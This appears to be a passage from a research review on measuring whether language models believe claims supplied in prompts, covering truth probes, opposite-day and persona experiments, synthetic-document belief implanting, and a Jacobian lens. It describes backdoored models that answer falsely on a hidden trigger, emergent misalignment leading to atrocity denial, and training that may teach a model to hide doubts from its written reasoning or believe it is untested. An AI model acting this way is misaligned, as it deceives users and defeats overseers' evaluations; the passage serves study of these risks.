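The second row shows that the probe responds sensibly to relevant information, although its training included no such context. The third row is close to a conflict test, because the premises are general knowledge and the prompt denies them. The output for supported hypotheses should have stayed at 0.50 or fallen if the network accepted the denial, and should have matched the output after the affirmed premises if the network ignored the denial and relied on what it had learned. The actual output was between these two predictions.

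Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premises with unrelated ones and measured

|p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |p(h; real premise) − p(h)|,

where p(h) is the output for the hypothesis alone. For the probe in the table, the typical value was 0.90, so unrelated statements moved it almost as far as relevant ones. Strings of random letters moved it slightly further than the real premises, with a value of 1.04. If the real premise moves an output from 0.50 to 0.78, a value of 0.90 means that an unrelated one moves it by about 0.25. The measure ignores direction, so irrelevant text may raise some outputs and lower others, whereas the real premises moved them the right way on average.

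A change in a single reading is therefore weak evidence that a passage has affected how a model represents the claim. An experimenter needs to test many questions and include a control with an irrelevant passage, as they would when counting answers.

Training the probe on examples that included the premises reduced these errors to 0.58 for unrelated statements and 0.52 for random letters. It also made the probe more responsive, with average outputs of 0.92 for supported hypotheses and 0.10 for contradicted ones. But this probe may have learned to detect whether a sentence follows from the text. The researchers' other dataset illustrates this because it describes pictures that the model cannot see, so the description is the only proper basis for judging a hypothesis. A probe trained with those descriptions still classified 94% of the hypotheses correctly.

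Schouten and colleagues also compared the base version of OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In the later layers of the tuned model, the probe's output depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. They suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even ones it would judge false on its own. The result comes from a single pair of models, but it contrasts with Du and colleagues' finding that tuned models generally gave in to false claims less often in their answers. Tuning might make a claim affect the network's internal state more strongly and also make the model more likely to contradict that claim in its answer.

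The researchers also pushed Llama 2 13B's activations for the premises towards the false end of the probe's direction. The probe's output for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the network seems to use a premise's position along this direction when it processes later sentences. But they measured the effect with the same direction and did not test whether the model's answers changed.

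Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure how a passage changes the truth direction. They had four models support or refute statements, with and without a passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one in both conditions, then calculated the angle between the two resulting vectors. The angle was larger for passages that contradicted what the models had learned than for passages that agreed with it.

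This is weaker evidence about truth than it appears, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how the passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51.

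### Opposite day and other conversations

A probe may also detect the answer the model is supposed to give. In ordinary use this is usually the true answer, so the two are hard to separate. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, separated them with a children's game. They told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. They then gave two examples, including one in which the model says the Earth is larger than the sun.

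The researchers had trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, reading the activations as the model processed each possible answer. For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the factual one, then summed the margins over all the questions. If the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1, the margin is 3. During opposite day, the total became negative, so the false answers now scored higher overall. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, since the game required wrong answers.

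A line about opposite day probably hadn't changed what Gemma believed about sound. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was detecting the behaviour the model treated as correct, which had matched the facts in the probe's training examples. They therefore trained a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples. The expected answer was true in some and false in others, so the new probe had to find a signal that tracked the facts.

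They then tested the new probe during longer conversations. One, from an earlier paper, was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers inserted both into Gemma's context as if it had taken part in them. Even with the new probe, the margin reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, though it stayed roughly the same throughout for general facts.

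Gemma's answers changed too. It answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly in an empty context and none of them after the conversation, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, for which the researchers had to treat one view of the model's own experience as factual.

One test by Lampinen and colleagues makes a real change of belief look less likely. It used a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious. The probe's readings moved back and forth as Gemma took each side, and the researchers conclude that the readings reflect the role the model is playing. Someone who thinks each character has its own beliefs could accept this result, but would have to say the beliefs change with every turn.

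Explicit fiction changed the probe's readings far less than the conversations did. When Gemma's context included a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more. The probe was therefore not simply detecting whatever the prompt stated. A model may represent a claim very differently when it appears to have defended the claim itself than when it has only written it into a story.

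The reversal was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion one, and largely absent in the 4-billion one. The researchers point out that the smallest model may just be worse at following long conversations. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect steadier readings from larger models. The probe trained without labels did worse, and after a long conversation it often scored below chance even on general facts.

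*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the extreme case of the opposite-day problem. If researchers train a probe only in situations where the model answers exactly as instructed, and the instruction ties the answer to the truth, more of the same data cannot show whether the probe has found the truth or the instructed answer. Training on mixed situations let a probe recover the truth perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested. However, that probe had a larger training set, including labelled examples from a kind of situation the first probe had not seen, so the comparison was not equal. Lampinen and colleagues' results also show that mixed training has limits, since it helped the probe separate truth from the expected answer on opposite day but not in a conversation about chakras.

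### Historical characters who believe false things

Sturgeon and colleagues found much more stable readings when models played historical figures. For each of 15 characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected, a control that most of the other experiments lack. If playing Darwin changed what the model treats as true, the truth readings for the first group should rise relative to those for the second.

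The comparison matters because a persona prompt lowered the readings for every kind of statement in Llama 3.3 70B, including simple true ones. In one of the layers tested, the average score fell by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed and by 1.88 for those the character would have rejected. Even the believed falsehoods did not move into the range of true statements. Text unrelated to the character can produce part of such a gap. Neutral encyclopaedia facts produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36 between the two groups, compared with 0.88 for biographical questions and answers about the character.

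Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the model's weights in three ways. One was persona fine-tuning, which trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Another was a longer method, Open Character Training, which used a written account of the character's voice and worldview to train the model first to prefer replies that fit the account, and then to describe itself as the character.

The third was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The examples here were mostly bad medical advice and none were about history, but the model became more inclined to deny atrocities and praise those who committed them.

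The researchers scaled the probe's output so that known false statements averaged 0 and known true ones averaged 1. They retrained the probe for each altered model because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they made the model appear to have stated a false claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

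| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke as Darwin in 98% of identity tests, but it usually gave up his false beliefs when challenged. It did not simply give in to every challenge, since it stood by true claims that Darwin would also have accepted 65% of the time when they were challenged. The low probe shift and the weak defence of his false beliefs both suggest that the model had learned to speak as Darwin without adopting his view of the world.

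The shifts are not strictly comparable. Elsewhere, the paper reports the character training figure as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods in an earlier layer. In the layer used for emergent misalignment, that gap is 0.201. The 0.28 comes only from statements that deny atrocities or praise their perpetrators, whereas the behavioural results for that model cover 13 categories. Some of those statements are value judgements, such as the claim that a dictator was a visionary leader, and a higher reading for these may show approval more than a change in factual belief. Readings for neutral subjects hardly moved.

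The methods also rank differently on behaviour than on probe readings. The character-trained model stood by its false claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, but its probe readings shifted less. Within the fine-tuned personas, the two measures agreed only loosely. The model stood by about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

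Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether their truth probe was only detecting what the character would say. They trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would believe from falsehoods the character would reject. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The network evidently represents what a historical figure would endorse separately from what the truth probe detects. However, a language model generated the two kinds of falsehood from different prompts, so the second probe may partly have learned differences in style.

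### A changed belief, or true according to this text

Suppose the passage about France raises a probe's output for "London is the capital of France" from 0.1 to 0.8. The model may believe the claim, or the probe may be detecting whether a sentence is true according to the passage. Even a reader who rejected the passage would need to track that to answer questions about it. When researchers train a probe on isolated facts, the training data cannot show whether the probe has learned to detect what the model believes or what the text says, because the data includes no passages that contradict the facts.

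Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts could also identify correct answers to questions about a supplied text. They present this as evidence that the truth direction is general, but we would equally expect this result if the direction represented truth according to whichever source is relevant, whether a passage or the model's memory.

A network can represent more than one point of view at once. Schouten and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhu and co-authors used short stories whose main character holds a belief that may be false. Simple probes could recover both what the character believed and what was true in the story. An experimenter who finds a signal that follows the passage should therefore look for another that does not. If a second probe still marks Paris as the capital, the first has probably found the passage's point of view.

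An unchanged reading is also ambiguous, because the model may have rejected the passage, or the probe may be detecting a stored association between France and Paris that no passage would affect. The experimenter could test the second explanation with passages that should change the model's belief, such as a reliable report that a small country has moved its capital. If the reading doesn't change for those passages either, then the unchanged reading for the London passage is little evidence that the model rejected it.

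*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) handles the ambiguity by defining a model's default belief as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. It checks consistency by asking each question five times. A good probe should still recover that answer when the model plays a character who denies the facts. This definition gives researchers a clear target, but it assumes that the assistant's answer is the real belief and that anything said in character departs from it. Using the same definition in a conflict test would mean assuming from the start that a passage cannot change the belief.

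The test also discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. For the remaining questions, the default belief and the truth are the same, so a probe that detects one will appear to detect the other. Questions to which the model has learned a false answer would show which one the probe detects. If a model has consistently learned the wrong producer of a film, a probe for its beliefs should favour the wrong name until a passage corrects it.

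Some sentences have no settled truth value for the model, perhaps because they concern an event after its training. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained only to separate true from false often labelled statements that were neither as one or the other. A reading near 1 after a passage could therefore occur even when the model treats the sentence as neither true nor false. A probe with a third category for such sentences would be safer.

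The best check would use a model whose beliefs researchers already knew. Cooney and colleagues tried to build this by training 13 models to say things they did not believe, and confirming the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Probes had detected prompted lies fairly well, and better in more capable models, but they were much less accurate on these 13. A judge that read the reasoning was right 82% of the time, after adjusting for the balance of honest and dishonest replies. Part of its advantage came from the researchers' choice of models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, even without a passage that might have changed those beliefs.

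## Testing whether the answer survives challenge and guides further reasoning

If neither one answer nor one probe reading can establish what a model believes, an experimenter can look at what else changes with the answer. Someone who believes that London is the capital of France will address a letter to the French government there, and will argue with anyone who says Paris. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure belief depth, the extent to which a claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. A model holds a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents known truths.

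### Prompts, edited weights and synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues used three methods to give Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time. For the first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts arguing for each claim as convincingly as it could, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second, AlphaEdit, changed the model's weights directly, for example by linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

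The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Only the prompted version resembles a conflict test. The other two change what the model has learned, so they allow a comparison with how a model uses a false claim once it is in the weights.

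The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some described events after the model's training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, so they contradicted nothing it had learned. Others were false accounts of earlier events or false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

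Three tests measured whether the model used a claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the model wrote software for a smart oven, answered a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each reply matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies.

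Claims implanted with documents did well on all three tests. So did prompted claims, except for blatantly false ones on practical tasks. Claims implanted by editing the model's weights did badly. AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others.

Copying cannot fully explain why prompted claims succeed, because the prompt does not contain a maintenance budget. But the model could be accepting the claims without believing them, just as a person can apply a premise throughout a budget without believing it.

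### What a challenge can show

The researchers then challenged the claims in three ways. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns.

The model often abandoned prompted claims. It kept most of the claims implanted with documents, apart from some blatant ones, and often defended the claims it kept with details from the documents. As a control, the researchers told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning, much as it had with the prompted claims.

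This is fairly good evidence that the prompted claims were shallow, but it doesn't show that the model never believed them. A model that drops a claim when told to answer from first principles may simply be following the newer instruction. The debate avoids this problem, but a model that gives way to good arguments may still have believed the claim a moment earlier. A prompted claim rests on one text, and a reader sincerely persuaded by one text should be fairly easy to dissuade.

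Models also differ in how they respond to challenges in general. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it does not abandon its answers more often when it is more confident. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this by replying to models' answers with challenges such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". Their score is +1 if the rate at which a model keeps its answers always rises with its confidence, and −1 if that rate always falls.

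GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities, but +0.64 when they calculated it by asking each question repeatedly. An answer that survives a challenge is therefore weak evidence of confidence unless the experimenter knows how that model usually behaves.

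The visible-answer effect that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma also appeared in GPT-4o and o1-preview. Because models can also overreact to criticism, an experimenter should challenge some true answers in the same words. If the model abandons true answers just as often as the answer it took from the passage, then abandoning the passage's answer isn't evidence about whether it believed the passage.

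### When a fine-tuned claim survives

An answer that survives challenge can also be misleading evidence of belief. The model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons before answering, and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning made little difference, and the model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. The researchers suggest that training may not teach models to question what they have learned.

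Synthetic document fine-tuning also seems to bypass judgement about sources. The training instilled the claims about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Adding notices that the documents were false weakened only the blatant claims, whereas a person who read thousands of articles marked as false would probably not come to believe them. Hedges and appeals to authority did make a difference in Du and colleagues' prompts, by contrast. A claim can therefore become deep with little weighing of evidence, or remain shallow even after a model has weighed it sensibly.

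### Ordinary and stricter truth probes

The internal evidence initially seemed to contradict the results of the challenges. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. Except for the most blatantly false claims, the probe mostly classified both prompted and fine-tuned falsehoods as true, and the facts they contradicted as false. By this measure, the prompt had changed the model's belief.

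A stricter probe gave a different result. Unlike an ordinary probe, which learns only from plain facts, it also learned from implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it could use any consistent difference between them and true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible of those implanted with documents.

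The difference a stricter probe detected may not be disbelief, because the researchers found that the probe relied partly on signals associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise, which could have left a trace in the model. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" that prompted claims are false. The challenges are better evidence for this than the stricter probe, because the probe also flagged kinds of fine-tuned claims that models generally defended.

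### Training a model to treat its prompt as fact

Sometimes researchers want a model to believe what a prompt tells it. For example, a safety test may be more realistic if the model believes it is not being tested. Instilling such beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat any claim in a special "facts" tag as something it knew.

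They put a false claim in the tag, followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true, and trained Qwen3-8B on the document. They repeated this with many claims, then tested the model on new ones. They also included true claims, empty tags and ordinary questions, so that the model would not treat the tag as a sign of falsehood or mention the claim when it was irrelevant.

Their belief rate is the share of replies that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt in the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 claims, the rate rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in claims.

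When the original model followed a claim, it usually said where the claim came from, and Sutradhar and Roger counted that as a failure. The 0.09 therefore does not mean that the model ignored the tag 91% of the time. In a smaller experiment with 80 unseen claims, the original model acted on the claim in 30% of replies but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. A conflict test that recorded only the answer would count the full 30%.

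Naming a source doesn't always imply disbelief. Someone who reads in a newspaper that an actor has retired may believe it and still mention the newspaper. The trained models were also more likely to cite the prompt for events that happened after their training, for which the prompt was their only source. The belief rate therefore measures whether a model treats a claim as something it already knew, which is a stricter standard than believing the claim.

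The automatic judge also made at least one error. In one published example, the tag says that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015. The question asks for a calculation "based on this account", and the model's reasoning refers to "the given account". The judge still counted the reply as belief without citation.

The task may also have been easier because the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On 50 claims from two public collections, the rate of simple belief without citation was about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and 0.6 after training on 4,000. On the researchers' own claims, the rates were about 0.54 and 0.76.

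### Push-back and the danger of training on the test

The trained model came close to synthetic document fine-tuning on causal questions and estimates, except for events after its training. It was weaker under push-back. In that test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. To pass, the model had to assert the claim at the start and again after both objections. It passed more often than the original model, but less often than models trained on documents about that one claim.

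Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without ever naming the tag or prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further and improved resistance to push-back, though not to the level of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

They warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy. The reward covered the written reasoning as well as the answer, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claims any more than before. Likewise, if a developer has trained a model to pass a conflict test, a good score may show only that the training worked.

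Results for a larger model suggest that a model can act on a claim without treating it as its own knowledge. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, Qwen3.6-27B had mostly learned to follow the tag. It acted on new claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### The Jacobian lens

Because the training could have hidden the model's doubts, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for them in its activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network tends to make the model output, now or later.

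To build the lens, researchers measure how a small change to the activations at layer l affects those at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They average these effects over many positions and about 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers, Jₗ, for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's usual conversion from activations to word scores, and softmax turns the scores into values that add up to 1. The averaging matters because it identifies what an activation would generally lead the model to say, even if the model never says it in this conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

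Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network.

Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in a model's middle layers as it answered. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag contained a false claim than when the prompt was empty. In a model fine-tuned on documents about one claim, they appeared only weakly for that claim but still appeared for other false claims. In the model trained on the tag, they appeared no more strongly for false claims in the tag than for true ones.

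The result for the original model is the relevant one for conflict tests, because it suggests that an ordinary model can process a passage while registering that the passage is false. However, the original model usually did not answer as if the claim were true, so the researchers fed it replies written by the trained model. Some of the doubt may have been a reaction to replies it would not have written. The researchers found a similar pattern when the models only read the prompt, which makes this explanation less likely.

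The low readings for the trained model are harder to interpret. The researchers had removed hedging and any hint of the true facts from its training documents, which may have made the model less inclined to express doubt about claims in the tag. Because the lens measures what a model is inclined to say, its readings are not fully independent of the behaviour that the training changed. The lens also came from the original model and may fit the trained one less well.

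### Why the internal readings disagree

The studies of internal signals seem to disagree about what a false prompt does to a model.

| Study | Model | What the prompt contained | Method | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schouten and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Denials of general knowledge | Truth probe | Between accepting and ignoring the denial |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | A long conversation defending a view | Truth probe | Reversed on the topic discussed |
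| Sturgeon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A historical role | Truth probe | Little movement towards "true" |
| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A persuasive case for one claim | Ordinary truth probe | Mostly true |
| Slocum and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Implanted true and false claims | Stricter truth probe | Different from known truths |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Qwen3-8B | One false claim in a tag | Jacobian lens | False |

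Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the studies used Llama 3.3 70B and got different results. The type of prompt probably matters more in those two studies. Telling a model to play Darwin gives it no argument for any of Darwin's false beliefs, but each of Slocum and colleagues' prompts contained an argument for one claim, and the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect. Slocum and colleagues also counted how often the probe's classification was reversed, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the average reading moved.

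The methods also detect different things. An ordinary probe may detect the answer that the conversation calls for, as Lampinen and colleagues' first probe did on opposite day, and after a persuasive system prompt that is the false answer. The lens measures a tendency to say "false" or "mistaken", which could persist even when the false answer is expected. The probe could therefore label the false answer "true" while the lens labels it "false" in the same model.

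The type of claim also matters, since even the ordinary probe still classified the most blatantly false claims as false. Averages over different mixtures of plausible and absurd claims will therefore differ even if the models and methods are the same. Running both methods on one model, with the same prompts and claims, would show how much their results really conflict. For now, the readings best fit the idea that a prompt can make a false claim the right answer in a conversation without removing the signs that the claim contradicts what the model has learned.

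### One degree of belief behind many answers

Depth tests usually score each reply separately. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number could predict all of a model's replies about a case. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, which player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how social science experiments had turned out.

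For each case, the researchers collected 16 replies. Three were judgements of probability and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They assumed that one hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the replies. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability p of "yes" was

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β log[z / (1 − z)].

Here α sets how readily the model says yes and β sets how sharply its decision depends on z. If α = −1 and β = 2, a model whose degree of belief z is 0.8 says yes about 85% of the time, and one whose z is about 0.62 says yes half the time. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest.

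For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was much lower for weaker models. For the best models, a stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies combined.

Pal and colleagues had found much less consistency in 2025. Their models estimated the probability of future events and then bet on a market, but they bet on the side their estimates implied at most 79% of the time. Several of those models are older. The models also saw the market's odds when they bet, which could have changed their estimates. Smolin and Wilder's method also allows for a consistent reluctance to bet, because α can account for it.

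Their results make it reasonable to estimate what a capable model believes, at least in the interpretationist sense, from several replies, but not from the single reply "London". None of their cases included a passage that contradicted a learned answer, so they don't show that one number would be enough in a conflict test.

That could be tested by using two hidden numbers for each case. Smolin and Wilder tried this and it did not improve their predictions, but it might in a conflict test. If one number predicted replies to questions about the document and a different one predicted decisions where the truth matters, that would suggest acceptance rather than belief. If a single number predicted both, the passage would have either changed the belief or failed to affect any of the replies, and the experimenter could tell which from the number's value. The test could not distinguish a model that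 believed the passage from one that pretended to in every task.

In their experiment with branching conversations, about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. A model that reads the same passage twice may therefore reach different beliefs by reasoning differently, so experimenters should run each test many times and report the spread of the results.

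### When a long conversation changes the answer

Most conflict tests use a short passage, but a model may spend hours reading documents or talking to a user. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers before and after debates, attempts at persuasion, long reading and online research. It also includes tasks in which choosing a tool implies taking a side.

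After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% and its actions in 40.0%. Reading long texts had a smaller effect, changing 27.2% of Grok 4's political answers and 13.5% of GPT-5's.

If a model's actions also change, it is less likely that the model was only repeating words, but it may still have been role-playing. The debaters had to argue for assigned sides, and they may have stayed in that role when they answered later questions. Many of the questions also concerned values or whether to comply with a request, and a model can become more willing to answer a risky question without changing its beliefs about the facts.

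It is also unclear how the reading affected the models. When Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question, the answers often changed about as much as before. They think the overall framing of the texts caused the change. If so, the models were not simply responding to evidence on the question. The researchers measured the changes immediately, so they could not tell whether any would have lasted.

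### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A new conversation removes the instructions, role and earlier answers that may have shaped a reply. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used new conversations to study answers that models had given under pressure to mislead. They asked the model to rate each answer on reported belief, meaning how likely the answer is to be true, and on commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend it.

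A model's commitment to an answer can differ greatly from its belief in it. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B gave false answers on request and rated its commitment at 0.44 on average. When it was also told to express maximum certainty, it rated its commitment at 0.85, but its reported belief stayed between 0.05 and 0.08. Defending an answer under challenge is closer to commitment than to belief, which is another reason not to rely on a challenge alone.

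Asad and colleagues then showed each model its answer in a new conversation that included the question but not the original instruction or ratings. When no one had asked for a false answer, two models gave ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 to the answers that an automatic monitor had judged deceptive, and 0.77 to 0.81 to their other answers. The low ratings therefore did not depend on the original conversation. But the models could still see their answers, so they may have been making a new judgment about the text instead of revealing what they had believed when they wrote it.

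Some models trained to give false answers were an exception. A hidden trigger, such as a woman's name in the question, made them answer falsely, and two of them gave those answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say these models behave as though they believe the false answers. However, the trigger was still in the prompt when the models gave these ratings, so the training may have distorted the ratings too.

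In a conflict test, a fresh conversation without the passage shows only whether the change in the model's answer was confined to the original conversation. A second fresh conversation, with the passage but without the original instruction or answer, reveals more about belief because the model can respond to the evidence without those other influences.

### One claim taken through the sequence

One false claim that Sutradhar and Roger use is that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. They actually founded it in Albuquerque in 1975. Suppose a model consistently answers 1975 when it is given no passage. An experimenter then supplies a passage with the false claim, asks for the true year, and gets 1978 in 80 of 100 runs.

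The experimenter copies each of those 80 conversations several times and continues each copy differently, so that one test cannot affect another. In the first set of copies, the user says that reliable sources disagree, and the model keeps 1978 in 24 of 80. When the passage correctly gives 1975, the model keeps that date in 72 of 80 after the same challenge. The model therefore does not abandon every answer that is challenged, and it abandons the false date much more often than the true one.

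If the model had defended 1978, the experimenter would want to read how it did so. When a user told one of Sutradhar and Roger's trained Llama models about records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, it replied that the office was only an early place of business. It also said that Gates and Allen wrote their first program for the Altair computer in 1978, moving another event from 1975 to fit the false date.

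In the second set of copies, the user wants to book a venue for Microsoft's sixtieth birthday and asks which year it will be. The answer is 2035 if the model uses what it learned in training and 2038 if it uses the passage. Neither year is in the prompt, so copying would not produce 2038. Suppose the model says 2038 in 64 of 80 copies.

One indirect question may not be enough. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that mild interference from the context can change even answers that a model otherwise gives with perfect consistency. The paper proposes checking whether the model's answers to related questions fit together. Here, the experimenter could also ask how old Gates was when Microsoft was founded, and whether Microsoft is older than Apple, which was founded in 1976.

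In Slocum and colleagues' study, models used prompted claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. The results so far match that pattern, and either acceptance or a weakly held belief could explain them. To distinguish the two, the experimenter asks a third set of copies how likely it is that Microsoft was founded in 1978. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

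| Test | Copying | Acceptance | Belief in this conversation | Claim learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the sixtieth birthday | Usually 2035 | 2038 if the premise covers the task | 2038 | 2038 |
| Stated probability of 1978 | Unclear | Low | High | High |
| Mild challenge | Unclear | Often gives way | Depends on trust in the passage | Usually keeps 1978 |
| Fresh conversation without the passage | 1975 | 1975 | 1975 | 1978 |

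If the model puts the probability at 15%, it was probably using 1978 as a premise, even though the experimenter had asked for the true year. If it gives 85%, the passage may have changed its belief, and its retreat under challenge may reflect a second change.

The experimenter finally opens two fresh conversations. In the one without the passage, the model outputs 1975, so the learned answer is intact. The other includes the passage, but the user asks only how likely the claim is to be true, before the model has given any answer. If the model outputs 20% here, compared with 85% in the original conversation, the higher figure probably came more from the model's earlier answer of "1978" than from the passage.
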